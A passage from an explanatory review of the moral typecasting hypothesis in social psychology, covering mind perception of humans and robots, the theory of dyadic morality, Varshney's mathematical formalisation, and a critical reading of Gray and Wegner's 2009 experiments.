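# Moral typecasting: do people see moral agents as less able to be wronged, and does this shape how they see AI?

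## Moral agents, moral patients and how people perceive minds

In 2009, Harvard psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed moral typecasting, a hypothesis in social psychology that the more people see someone as a doer of good or evil, the less they see that person as someone others can hurt or help. They also claimed the reverse, that people see a victim as less capable of doing right or wrong. Psychologists have since asked similar questions about robots, chatbots and other AI systems, which people tend to see as having some power to act but very little feeling. This research concerns perception, and no survey of opinion could settle whether a machine can actually do wrong or be wronged.

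### Two moral roles

Gray and Wegner's *Moral Typecasting* (2009) introduces the two roles with a theft. A theft requires a thief, because a missing thing that nobody took is just lost. It also requires an owner whom the loss harms. If the taking hurt no one, an onlooker might say only that the taker had acquired something.

The thief here is the moral agent, someone who can do right or wrong and so can earn praise or blame. The owner is the moral patient, someone whom others can wrong or benefit. These two capacities are called moral agency and moral patiency. Kind acts also have an agent and a patient, such as the giver of a charitable gift and the person who benefits from it.

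An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. A thief can be burgled, and the owner of stolen property can cheat on her taxes. Both roles come in degrees. People hold an adult more responsible than a child for the same harm, and they usually think the child is easier to hurt. Some beings are almost entirely one or the other. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) give the puppy as an example of a mere patient, which people protect from harm and do not blame for injustice. Corporations are the opposite, with a lot of responsibility and few rights.

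The same paper claims more broadly that people understand every moral wrong through a mental template with two roles, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. Psychologists call this pair the moral dyad. If the template exists, people should fill in a missing role, looking for a culprit when they see suffering and a victim when they see wrongdoing. This inference is called dyadic completion.

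### Agency and experience

People's beliefs about what another being can do or suffer depend partly on what sort of mind they think it has. Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to another being or thing. People can only attribute these capacities, since nobody can observe another mind directly.

Much of the research groups these capacities into agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure, hunger and fear.

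The word "agency" is ambiguous here, because agency as a dimension of mind differs from moral agency. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, point out that someone can deserve blame for a harm done on impulse, with little planning or self-control. A person may therefore rate a culprit high on blame and low on agency without contradiction. Studies of blame and studies of planning ability can easily seem to disagree when they have measured different things. In what follows, "agency" alone means the mental capacity, and "moral agency" means the capacity to do right or wrong.

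### The 2007 mind survey

The standard evidence for the two dimensions comes from an online survey. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested researchers' general assumption that people place minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. The survey used 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The other six were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet picks up social signals by sight and sound and responds with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling.

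Each respondent chose a survey on one question and answered it for all 78 possible pairs of characters. In one survey, respondents rated which character in each pair was more capable of feeling pain, on a five-point scale with "much more this one" at both ends. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked better. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, or about 100 surveys per question. Respondents were a convenience sample who arrived through links on psychology websites. They were mostly women, mostly white and mostly Christian, with an average age of 30.

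The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which identifies capacities whose ratings rise and fall together across the characters. It produced two groups, experience and agency. Experience included 11 capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency included seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%.

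Some capacities belong to both experience and agency. A capacity's loading shows how closely it follows a dimension. Hunger mainly follows experience (.97 on experience, .15 on agency), and self-control mainly follows agency (.18 on experience, .97 on agency). Consciousness (.71 and .69) and thought (.68 and .73) follow both about equally.

The characters spread out over the resulting chart as follows:

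| Character | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Adult woman, adult man, the respondent | high | high |
| Infant, dog | low | high |
| God | high | low |
| Robot (Kismet) | moderate | almost none |
| Fetus, man in a vegetative state | low | some |
| Dead woman | almost none | almost none |

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, describe the robot Kismet as ranking between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old on agency, and about level with the dead woman on experience. Their own respondents rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, so low ratings for feeling have persisted with a newer AI system.

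Later researchers have disputed the number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people see mental life as having two core components. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* reports four studies with a wider set of capacities, and all four point to three dimensions. Agency and experience are best treated as a useful way to sort characters, and most of the typecasting literature uses them.

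### How the two dimensions bear on morals

For one of the personal judgments in the 2007 survey, respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated strongly with the characters' perceived agency (r = .82) and only weakly with their perceived experience (r = .22). For another, respondents chose which character it would be more painful to harm if they were forced to harm one. Those answers correlated strongly with experience (r = .85) and weakly with agency (r = .26). Gray and colleagues concluded that people link agency to moral agency, and so to responsibility, and link experience to moral patiency, and so to rights.

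That conclusion is reasonable, but each half has a weakness. One of the seven capacities that make up agency is "morality", which the survey explained as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, so some of the connection between agency and deserved punishment was built into the measure. The question about harm measured respondents' own reluctance to harm a character, which is related to believing that the character can be wronged but may also reflect fondness. And with only 13 characters, one or two unusual ones, such as God, can change a correlation considerably.

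The other four judgments were liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy and believing that it has a soul. Each correlated with both dimensions, at between .38 and .72. People seem to care more about a being if they think it can plan, and also if they think it can feel.

### Why the robot's place is not yet typecasting

People in the survey rated the robot Kismet as having a fair amount of agency and almost no ability to feel. These ratings are consistent with the typecasting hypothesis, but they don't show that people saw less feeling in Kismet because they saw agency in it.

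There is a simpler explanation for the robot's low experience score. Respondents read about a machine with a face that responds to people, and nothing in the description suggested that it could feel hunger or pain. They could have scored it near zero on experience whatever they thought of its ability to plan. The adults on the same chart scored higher than the robot on agency and still scored high on experience, while the dead woman scored low on both. If agency alone reduced perceived experience, the adults should have scored low on experience too.

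The design could not have detected typecasting in any case. Largely separate samples rated the different capacities, so most of the people who judged Kismet's ability to plan did not judge its ability to feel pain. The data therefore can't show how a person's view of a robot's feelings changes when their view of its moral agency changes. To find out, a researcher would have to describe the same robot to two groups of readers, as sorting parcels for one and as committing or preventing a crime for the other, and then compare how much feeling each group saw in it. Even then, a robot would be an awkward test case because its score for experience starts so low that it has little room to fall.

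### Three meanings of "inverse relation"

Gray and Wegner describe typecasting as an inverse relation between perceived moral agency and perceived moral patiency. This description can be read as at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

**The role claim** is that nobody is both agent and patient in a single event. In a theft, for example, the thief is the agent and the owner is the patient. This is true almost by definition, apart from odd cases such as people who harm themselves. The same person can still be an agent in one event and a patient in another, so the claim implies nothing about how people see the thief after the theft.

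**The correlation claim** is that when people rate many individuals on how much blame or praise each deserves and how much pain each feels, those who score high on one scale will score low on the other. Gray and Wegner report this pattern for 14 people, including saints, murderers and victims. Such a result depends heavily on which individuals are rated. It can also arise without either perception affecting the other. For example, children seem less responsible and more sensitive than adults, and their age may explain both.

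The 2007 survey does not support the correlation claim, because its method of analysis keeps the two dimensions uncorrelated by construction. Gray and Wegner answer that dimensions which can be separated need not be independent, and they propose rotating the chart's axes by 45 degrees. One new axis is the sum of agency and experience, which amounts to how much mind a character has. The other is the difference between them, which amounts to whether the character is more of a feeler or more of a doer. The difference axis looks like typecasting, but rotating the axes does not move the points on the chart, so it shows only that the hypothesis is consistent with the survey.

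If anything, the capacities behind the chart are positively correlated. None of the published loadings is negative. Pain loads .89 on experience and .41 on agency, while planning loads .55 on experience and .82 on agency. Multiplying the two loadings on each dimension and adding the products gives an implied correlation of about .83 between pain and planning. Across these 13 characters, the ones people thought better at planning were generally the ones they thought more capable of pain.

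**The causal claim** is that seeing someone as more of a moral agent causes people to see them as less of a moral patient, even in matters unconnected with the original deed. Suppose the thief trips a week later and scrapes his hands. The claim predicts that people who know about the theft will think the fall hurts him less. Testing this requires an experiment that changes one perception and then measures the other, which several of the 2009 studies tried to do. The claim also has two directions, and one could hold without the other. Wrongdoing might make people seem less easy to hurt while suffering doesn't make them seem less responsible, or the reverse.

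The causal claim can be true even if the correlation claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate an ordinary man's capacity for pain at 90 out of 100 and a rock's at 4, and that learning he committed a crime lowers the man's rating to 80. Moral agency has then lowered perceived patiency, as typecasting predicts. But across a list of men, dogs and rocks, targets with more moral agency will still tend to be rated higher in patiency, because the ten-point drop is small compared with the gap between a man and a rock. One research team could therefore correctly report a negative effect while another correctly reports a positive correlation.

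### Three accounts

Gray and Wegner defend the typecasting account, on which seeing someone as a moral agent makes people see them less as a moral patient, and vice versa.

Khamitov and colleagues contrast moral typecasting with the dehumanisation account, which holds that people deny human mental qualities such as reason, self-control or emotional depth to those who do harm. On this account, bad conduct lowers both perceived agency and moral standing, which is how far people take someone's interests to count for their own sake.

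According to the remaining account, perceived agency and patiency rise together. In an example from Ladak and colleagues, which covered 14 AI systems, people who saw more agency or experience in a system also attributed more moral agency and moral patiency to it.

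## The typecasting view: why the two moral roles should exclude each other

Gray and Wegner derive typecasting from the structure of a single moral act. They argue that people understand a moral event as one party doing something to another, give each party only one of the two roles, and keep seeing a person in that role after the event. The first two claims are fairly easy to accept, but the theory depends on the third, which is much bolder.

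### From a single act to a lasting role

Whether an action is a moral matter often depends on who or what it affects. Gray and Wegner's example is firing a rifle, which people judge very differently depending on whether the target is an old tin can, a duck, a kitten or a schoolyard. In their view, rule-breaking and even private gratitude have moral significance only because an agent and a patient are present or could be.

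People know that some relationships, such as belonging together, are mutual and that others, such as dominance, run one way. If they learn that Ann dominates Ben, they infer that Ben does not dominate Ann. Gray and Wegner treat moral acts as one-way, because one person performs a theft or a rescue and another receives it. They accept that people can help or harm themselves, but they regard these cases as untypical. In their 2012 paper on mind perception, Gray and colleagues imagine a thief who is also his own victim. He is just taking money out of his own wallet, so the act is no longer a moral one.

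Finally, the typecasting view requires that people keep seeing someone in a moral role after the event is over. Gray and colleagues compare this to the career of Leonard Nimoy, who played the coldly rational Spock in *Star Trek*. Audiences assumed Nimoy was as rational as Spock and had trouble accepting him in other parts. If people treat moral roles the same way, they will assume a villain has the mind of a doer and struggle to see him as a victim later.

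This last step does not follow from the one before it. A middle manager dominates her staff and takes orders from her director, and people easily understand that she does both. Every sale has one buyer and one seller, yet people don't see shopkeepers as less able to buy things. Hurting is also less one-way than dominating. Each punch in a fight has one thrower and one recipient, but the two fighters hurt each other. So Gray and Wegner also have to assume that people turn a role in one event into a lasting trait. They say only that the division of roles is "likely to extend" to how people see each other in general.

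Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, suggests why people might make this leap. When someone looks like both a threat and a victim, an onlooker may be unsure whether to attack or protect them, and giving them one main role makes the decision easier. This is a reasonable guess about how typecasting could be useful, but people often need both responses at once, as when a householder calls the police and an ambulance for an injured burglar.

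### What typecasting predicts

If people do carry roles over, two predictions follow.

**On the typecasting view, moral agents should seem less sensitive to pain and pleasure, and moral patients should seem less deserving of blame and praise.** Gray and Wegner apply this to good deeds as well as bad ones, so even a saint's pain should seem milder. Dislike can't explain that prediction, though it could explain why people would care less about a murderer's pain.

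**A person's companion should seem to have the opposite role.** If a neutral bystander stands next to someone who is easily hurt, the bystander should seem more capable of earning praise or blame. Next to a hero or a villain, the same bystander should seem more sensitive to pain. Gray and Wegner suggest that anyone who wants to look benevolent should stand near a victim and smile. They also predict that people angry at a wrongdoer will feel little sympathy for him but extra sympathy for his companion, even if the companion has suffered no harm.

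Gray and Wegner are less clear about how strong these effects should be. They describe moral agency and patiency as "distinct but overlapping dimensions", but soon afterwards call moral agent and moral patient mutually exclusive categories. If the categories excluded each other, people would think that a convicted murderer feels nothing when he breaks his leg, which is hard to believe. The claim worth testing is the weaker one, that seeing someone as more of an agent makes them seem somewhat less of a patient.

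Gray and Wegner also think typecasting explains some older findings. People readily help those whom circumstances have harmed, but not those who brought trouble on themselves. People also hold the sick less responsible for what they do. Both findings fit the theory, but neither is strong evidence for it. For example, illness limits what people can do, so an observer could excuse a sick person without typecasting them.

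Typecasting predicts that victims will attract less blame, so victim-blaming looks like evidence against it. According to the just world hypothesis, people want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve, so they look for faults in those who suffer. Gray and colleagues reply that studies of victim-blaming often make participants uncomfortable or complicit in the suffering. In one study they cite, participants blamed the victim only when they were themselves responsible for the suffering. The two theories could both be right about different observers, with typecasting describing uninvolved ones.

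### Dyadic completion and the wider theory

Typecasting later became part of the theory of dyadic morality, a general account of moral judgment. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) introduces the account with a made-up verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what gishing is, but they immediately judge that the man did something wrong. They seem to react to the structure of the event, in which someone acts on purpose and someone vulnerable suffers.

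Schein and Gray define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, and they hold that people perceive it intuitively and by degrees. They count harm as one of three ingredients of moral condemnation, along with a broken norm and negative feeling. Their example of an act without harm is an adult spitting in his own soup before eating it. This is disgusting and breaks a norm, but it doesn't strike people as immoral in the way cruelty does.

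The theory's other main prediction is dyadic completion, in which people fill in a missing culprit or victim. Gray and colleagues illustrate it with the Kanizsa triangle, an optical illusion in which three notched discs at the corners make viewers see a triangle that isn't drawn. When people see suffering but no human culprit, they may blame something else. In medieval France, for example, people tried and hanged a pig that had been found beside a dead child.

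Gray and colleagues also report that American states with worse health have a larger share of people who believe strongly in God, which they interpret as people finding an agent behind their suffering. This is weak support, since the states differ in many other ways, including income. In a better-controlled experiment, participants found electric shocks of the same voltage more painful when someone gave them on purpose than when they were accidental. But this experiment measured how much pain victims felt, not whether onlookers imagine a victim.

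Completion and typecasting come from the same template, but completion gives a role to somebody else, while typecasting takes a role away from the person who already has the other one. Someone who reads about a fraud might complete the dyad by imagining ruined pensioners. To typecast the fraudster, the reader would also have to think he feels less pain than other people.

In 2009, Gray and Wegner presented the prediction about companions, that people near a victim look more like moral agents, as part of typecasting. By 2012, Gray and colleagues were citing the same finding as an example of completion. The later classification makes more sense, because a result about companions could show that people fill in missing roles, but not whether wrongdoers seem harder to hurt.

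### Varshney's formula

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, has put the theory into mathematical form so that AI systems could use it to compute moral judgments. He represents a moral event as a graph with two nodes and an arrow from agent to patient. A is how intentional the agent seems, P is how vulnerable the patient seems, and H, the weight on the arrow, is how strongly the action seems to cause the harm. He then calculates perceived wrongness, W, as follows:

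W = k(A × P × H)^α

The weight k is larger for acts that people find especially outrageous, such as breaking a sacred taboo. The exponent α represents how strongly a community reacts to moral wrongs in general. Because the three perceptions are multiplied, wrongness is zero if any of them is zero. In Varshney's example, people see nothing wrong in damaging a rock because it cannot suffer.

He writes typecasting as a constraint on the same letters:

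A ∝ 1/P

This means A equals some constant c divided by P, so doubling one halves the other. The constraint should link the agency and vulnerability of a single entity, because Varshney explains in words that people who see an entity as a powerful agent stop seeing that same entity as vulnerable. A thief's agency should therefore be tied to the thief's own vulnerability, while the wrongness formula should combine the thief's agency with the owner's vulnerability. In that formula, A belongs to the agent and P to the patient. If the constraint linked those two quantities, A × P would always equal c, and the formula would reduce to W = k(cH)^α. The victim's vulnerability and the culprit's intentions would then make no difference to how wrong an act seemed, which contradicts the theory.

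Even with that correction, the constraint can't apply to everything. Suppose, for illustration, that both qualities run from 0 to 100 and that c is 2,500, so a person who scores 50 on one scores 50 on the other. A stone with a vulnerability of 1 would then have an agency of 2,500, far above any person's. At a vulnerability of zero, the value Varshney gives the rock, no agency score satisfies the formula. So the constraint can hold only among beings that people already see as having minds.

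The formula also has to be restricted to changes in how one particular person is seen. In the 2007 mind survey, respondents saw adults and infants as both high in experience, but adults as far higher in agency. If those ratings stand in for Varshney's two quantities, no single value of c fits both groups, so c would have to differ from one individual to another. Applied to one man, the formula would predict that if his perceived agency rose from 50 to 100 after news of a crime, his perceived vulnerability would fall from 50 to 25.

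That is a much more precise prediction than Gray and Wegner's, which is only that one quality falls as the other rises. A straight line or a small dip would fit theirs equally well. The exact shape also creates a problem for Varshney's proposal that communities differ in their sensitivity to typecasting. He defines sensitivity as the derivative dA/dP, or how fast perceived agency changes as perceived vulnerability changes. Under his constraint this derivative is −c/P², which varies with P, so a community would not have one fixed sensitivity.

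Varshney says he is formalising an existing theory, and he presents no evidence that it is true. His formula so far adds no evidence that people typecast, but writing it down shows what the verbal theory leaves unspecified.

### Is the dyad too narrow?

Arico (2012), in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, objects to the argument's premise that morality is defined by an agent and a patient. He considers this definition far too narrow to cover all of morality, or even all of moral psychology. He also doubts that the 2009 experiments show typecasting, but his objection to the definition doesn't depend on their results.

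Some acts that people condemn seem to have no victim, such as burning a flag in private. Others seem to affect only the person who does them, such as wasting one's talents or taking drugs alone. If people regard these acts as moral wrongs, they appear to make moral judgments without a dyad of agent and victim.

The dyadic theorists reply that people who condemn such acts see victims in them, even if researchers do not. Gray and colleagues describe a study in which participants reported victims for violations of fairness, loyalty, authority and purity as well as for direct harms. Participants also read about a flag-burning and then rated the pain of minor injuries such as a stubbed toe. Those who thought the flag-burning more immoral rated the injuries as more painful. They did not rate unpleasant foods as more disgusting, so a generally bad mood is unlikely to explain the result.

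This reply answers part of the objection. Typecasting is a hypothesis about perception, so it requires only that people perceive a victim, even if nobody was hurt. But the reply can't show that morality itself is dyadic, because no study of what people perceive could.

The evidence also gives weaker support to the claim that harm underlies every moral judgment. The theory predicts that people who already think an act is wrong will see harm in it, so condemnation and perceived victims could be linked even if disgust or loyalty produced the condemnation. And if a soul, a nation or a future generation can count as a victim, a theorist could find a victim for almost any wrong.

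Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, take a different approach to counterexamples, arguing that the dyad is a fuzzy template rather than a strict definition. Penguins don't refute people's idea of a bird as something small that flies. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that dyadic theorists appeal to such templates while also describing moral situations in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. This criticism seems fair. A template that allows exceptions is safe from individual counterexamples, but it can't support the claim that people understand every moral wrong as a dyad. Schein and Gray acknowledge that the earlier claims for dyadic morality went beyond the evidence, and offer their 2018 paper as an attempt to narrow the gap.

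Acts that affect only the doer are a more awkward problem for typecasting. Schein and Gray rightly point out that John Harvey Kellogg, the cereal maker, condemned masturbation because he thought it was terribly harmful. But if the person harmed is the one who masturbates, Kellogg saw one person as both agent and patient in the same event, and typecasting starts from the claim that people do not do this. Using this case to defend the link between morality and harm therefore weakens the claim that the roles exclude each other.

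Gray and colleagues can reconcile suicide with typecasting by saying that people assign one of the two roles to someone else. Observers may treat the dead person as an agent whose family are the victims, or as a victim whom others drove to suicide. People do sometimes talk about suicide in these ways. The explanation is less convincing for a man who ruins his health by drinking, since people can both blame and pity him without bringing in anyone else.

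### Does typecasting need all morality to be dyadic?

Typecasting requires only that people see a doer and a recipient in many moral events, not all, and carry those roles over to other settings. It is hard to dispute that many events look this way. When researchers asked roughly 100 people from various cultures to name an immoral act, 51% named killing, rape or some other intentional harm to another person, and another 19% named stealing. If some people also condemn solitary acts for reasons unrelated to harm, typecasting might not apply to those acts, but it could still shape how people see thieves and murderers.

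Even if people saw an agent and a patient in every moral event, that wouldn't establish typecasting, because they might not carry those roles over to the next event. According to the abstract of Schein and Gray's paper, perceiving harm leads people to judge an act immoral, and judging an act immoral leads them to perceive harm. Neither process requires people to think that a wrongdoer feels less pain.

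Researchers could test the two theories together by measuring how sensitive to pain a flag-burner seems to people who condemn him. If these people really perceive a victim, typecasting predicts that the flag-burner will seem a little less sensitive than other people, as a thief should. If he seems as sensitive as anyone else, either they perceive the victim too faintly to see him as a moral agent in the relevant sense, or they do not extend that role from the act to the man who did it.

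## The 2009 experiments and their replication

Gray and Wegner tested typecasting in eleven experiments, grouped into seven studies. They approached people on and around a city campus, in dining halls, shopping centres and train stations, and offered a candy bar to anyone whose survey took longer than a minute. Samples ranged from about 30 people to about 100. Every experiment came out as the hypothesis predicts, but the largest differences mostly have simpler explanations, and the most direct tests of typecasting produced small differences.

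### Children, disabled adults and saints

The 69 participants in Study 1a read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard cuts Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how responsible Sam was, how intentional his behaviour was and how much pain Roger felt. They thought the young Sam was less responsible and acted less intentionally than the adult Sam, and that the young Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger.

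Gray and Wegner count this as an inverse relation between moral agency and moral patiency, which in a sense it is, but the characters' ages could explain both results. The experiment also measured responsibility in one character and pain in another. No participant said how much pain Sam would feel, so the data can't show that people who see a character as more responsible also see that same character as less sensitive to pain.

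Study 1b varied disability instead of age. Sixty people read about either Matthew, a man with a severe intellectual disability and the mental functioning of an eight-year-old, or Chris, an ordinary man in his twenties who is fairly satisfied with his life. Matthew or Chris then killed a man and stole a painting on a mafia boss's orders, and defused a bomb and rescued hostages on a police sergeant's orders. On seven-point scales, participants rated Matthew lower than Chris on responsibility and intention (4.25 against 5.54) and higher on capacity for pain and pleasure (5.83 against 4.28). The pattern was the same for good and bad deeds.

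These are among the largest differences in the paper. Unsurprisingly, people blame a man less if he has the understanding of a child, and courts often do the same. The pain ratings are more surprising, because an intellectual disability isn't an obvious reason to feel more pain or pleasure, and the description of Chris, with his happy and sad memories, said more about feelings than the description of Matthew did. Typecasting would explain the gap, but participants may instead have thought of Matthew as a child and applied to him their beliefs about children's pain.

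It is also strange that Chris scored barely above the midpoint, when the statements were that he can experience pain and pleasure. Hardly anyone doubts that a healthy man feels pain. Participants probably answered a slightly different question, perhaps how easily he gets hurt.

Neither comparison included anyone with more moral agency than an ordinary adult, so for Study 2 Gray and Wegner drew up a list of 14 people. Three were heroes (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.) and three were villains (Osama bin Laden, Hitler and the serial killer Ted Bundy). Another three were likely moral patients (an orphan, a victim of date rape and a man with Down's syndrome), and five were neutral, including Britney Spears and a radiology technician. Thirty-eight participants imagined each person stepping barefoot on a piece of glass hidden in a carpet, and circled a cartoon face to show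 how much it hurt. They also rated how much blame or praise each person deserved for their actions in life. Gray and Wegner measured moral agency as the distance from the middle of that scale, so both heroes and villains could score high.

Across the 14 people, average blame or praise correlated with average pain at r = −.67. The correlation was about the same without the villains (−.64) and without the heroes (−.66). In a second version, participants estimated how long each person could keep a hand in ice water, and the correlation between moral agency and sensitivity to pain was −.78.

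The correlation of −.67 is imprecise because it rests on only 14 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −.22 to −.89. The choice of people matters even more. The three patients stayed on the list in every version, and Gray and Wegner do not report the correlation without them, so much of it may come from the contrast between world-famous leaders and killers on one side and an orphan on the other. Two of the three heroes are a nun and a monk known for self-denial, and the third, King, went to jail and faced violence for his cause. People might expect all three to bear pain well because of the lives they led, regardless of how moral they seem.

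### Michael and Jeffrey

Gray and Wegner tested whether one perception changes the other by asking participants to compare two fictional men, Michael and Jeffrey. The scale ran from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 for "Can't decide". An average other than 4 means participants leaned towards one of the men, and it can differ from 4 by at most three points.

Study 3a varied moral patiency. Its 78 participants read that Michael was genetically sensitive to pain, that Jeffrey was genetically less sensitive, and that the two had stolen a car together. The participants held Jeffrey slightly more responsible for the theft.

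Studies 3b and 3c varied moral agency instead. In 3b, both men walk out of a meeting to protest a new chief executive's plan to scrap their company's environmental policies, and Jeffrey walks out first. Both later get scalding coffee spilled on them in a restaurant. The 50 participants thought the coffee hurt Michael more. In 3c, the two men push polluting policies to raise profits, and Jeffrey takes the lead and fires an employee who disagrees. The 42 participants again thought the coffee hurt Michael more, but by a smaller margin.

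In Study 4a, Gray and Wegner tested whether leaders seem tougher than followers even when they aren't leading people into anything morally significant. The 103 participants read one of two stories. In one, Jeffrey persuades Michael to leave a restaurant without paying, and in the other he persuades Michael to book particular flights for a business trip. Participants thought Jeffrey acted about equally intentionally in both. In each story, the two men later trip and scrape their hands. People who read about the restaurant thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey did, while people who read about the flights saw no reliable difference.

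In Study 4b, Michael is a chief executive who worked his way up from the mail room, while Jeffrey works in a nursing home and is secretly a psychopath who enjoys hurting people and animals. Thirty participants rated Michael as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. Another 35 read that both men were out walking at night with a murderer on the loose, and guessed that Michael was more likely to be the victim.

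Study 5 tested the claim the theory most depends on, that someone's role in one event affects how people see them in the next. Its 101 participants read that Jeffrey, who is competing with Michael for a promotion, hides cocaine in Michael's desk and gets him fired. In later scenes, each man short-changes a waitress, and each trips and scrapes his hands. According to Gray and Wegner, participants blamed Jeffrey more than Michael for the short-changing and thought the fall hurt Michael more than Jeffrey.

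| Study | Difference between the men | What participants compared | Average distance from "Can't decide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Jeffrey is less sensitive to pain | Responsibility for a car theft | 0.41 |
| 3b | Jeffrey leads a protest | Pain from hot coffee | 0.84 |
| 3c | Jeffrey leads a polluting scheme | Pain from hot coffee | 0.36 |
| 4a | Jeffrey leads the way out of a restaurant without paying | Pain from a fall | 0.53 |
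| 4a | Jeffrey leads the choice of flights | Pain from a fall | 0.09 (not significant) |
| 4b | Jeffrey is a psychopath, Michael an executive | Chance of being murdered | 1.23 |
| 5 | Jeffrey frames Michael | Blame for short-changing | 0.24 |
| 5 | Jeffrey frames Michael | Pain from a fall | 0.27 |

The 2009 paper contains two apparent misprints. Its summary table gives 0.46 for Study 3c, but the average in the text (3.64) and the significance test both fit 0.36. In Study 5, the printed averages run opposite to the result Gray and Wegner describe, if the scale ran as it did in the other studies. They may have reversed the scale, but only the size of the two Study 5 differences is safe to use.

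All of these shifts are under one point except the one in Study 4b, which is also the hardest to interpret. Participants may have thought that a murderer would have more trouble with a psychopath than with an executive, or that a rich executive is a more tempting target. Someone can also be an unlikely victim and still be easy to wrong. A question about pain would have been more informative. Participants saw the executive as more daring, so ordinary toughness would predict that he feels less pain, whereas typecasting would predict that the psychopath does.

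In Study 5, participants could have blamed Jeffrey more for cheating the waitress without typecasting anyone, because it was his second bad act and people are usually harder on repeat offenders. The pain result is a better test, but the difference is only about a quarter of a point. It might also reflect pity for Michael, who had just lost his job and whom participants rated 4.70 out of 5 for sadness. Gray and Wegner didn't include a third man who had neither framed anyone nor lost his job, so we can't tell whether Michael's fall seemed worse than usual or Jeffrey's seemed milder. Only the second would show a wrongdoer losing moral patiency.

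### What comparing two people does to the answers

Gray and Wegner say they often asked participants to compare two people because this method picks up small effects. In their pretests, some effects were harder to see without a comparison. That is a sensible reason, but relying on comparisons limits what the results show.

Suppose a participant reads about two men who differ mainly in that one led a walkout and the other followed. When she must say which of them the coffee hurt more, she has almost nothing but that difference to go on, though she might never have connected it with burns if she hadn't been asked to compare the men. The comparison can therefore produce a difference that would disappear if people read about one man at a time, which is usually how they read about heroes and criminals in the news.

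This doesn't explain why participants tended to pick the follower or the victim as the one in more pain. Gray and Wegner point out that if people simply wanted justice, they should have imagined the worse man suffering more. So participants did share some belief that connects Jeffrey's behaviour with feeling less pain, even if the question prompted them to use it.

Jeffrey was also the agent in all of these stories, so the names or the scale could have biased the results. The flights story makes this unlikely, since Jeffrey had the leading role there too and participants saw no difference in pain.

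A bigger worry is the small samples. Three of the most important results are only just significant at the conventional 5% level: the pain ratings in Study 3c, the contrast between the two stories in Study 4a, and the pain ratings in Study 5. If the true effects were exactly as large as the reported ones, each test would come out significant a little more than half the time, and all three together about one time in six. This is a reason to expect smaller effects from a larger study. It isn't evidence that anyone did anything wrong, because the calculation singles out weak results after the fact.

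### The teacher on the train and the pain pills

Study 6 tested whether a person's companion affects how others see him. David, a high school science teacher, shares a train cabin with Alex. For some of the 76 participants, Alex was a Red Cross pilot and former army medic with a medal for his service. For the others, he was a scared eleven-year-old on his way to an orphanage. In the story, terrorists board the train and decide to torture everyone, and the passengers eventually revolt. Participants rated on four-point scales how much torture each character could withstand and how responsible each was for the revolt. They rated David as more responsible when he sat beside the orphan than beside the pilot (2.46 against 2.07), and as more sensitive to pain when he sat beside the pilot (2.07 against 1.54).

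Participants rated David and Alex separately, so this result doesn't depend on asking them to choose between the two. But they could have reached it by reasoning about the story. A teacher probably did more for the revolt than a frightened boy in the same cabin, and less than a veteran of several wars. David, the teacher, may also have seemed more sensitive to pain because of the contrast with the veteran, as a man of average height looks short next to a basketball player. To show that moral roles matter, Gray and Wegner would have needed another version in which David sits beside someone as tough as the veteran but morally unremarkable, such as a mountaineer.

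The most striking result comes from Study 7, where people on average gave more imaginary pain to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to strangers with ordinary jobs. Half of the 83 participants imagined that a drug called Salinex caused a few minutes of pain, and the other half imagined that it caused a few minutes of pleasure. They divided three tablets between two people, and did this for all 21 possible pairs from a group of seven: the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan, a date rape victim and Ted Bundy. Bundy got the most pain, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then the teacher and the technician, then the orphan and the rape victim. One participant wrote of the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain." When the drug caused pleasure, the order was reversed.

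However, the instructions gave participants a strong hint by asking them to keep in mind that some people may be more sensitive to pain or pleasure than others. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they designed the study to highlight sensitivity, and that it doesn't show how often people would think of it on their own.

They also argue that participants had good reason to avoid looking cruel, and some laughed nervously while assigning pain to an elderly nun. This makes it less likely that people were just trying to please the experimenters. But participants may have thought that Mother Teresa would volunteer to take the pain for someone else, or that a monk has little use for a pleasure pill. The monk explanation fits the data fairly well, since the difference between the saints and the neutral people was much clearer for pleasure than for pain. People also had an obvious motive to punish Bundy,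 so his share is weak evidence of how sensitive they thought he was.

### Less sensitive, or just tougher?

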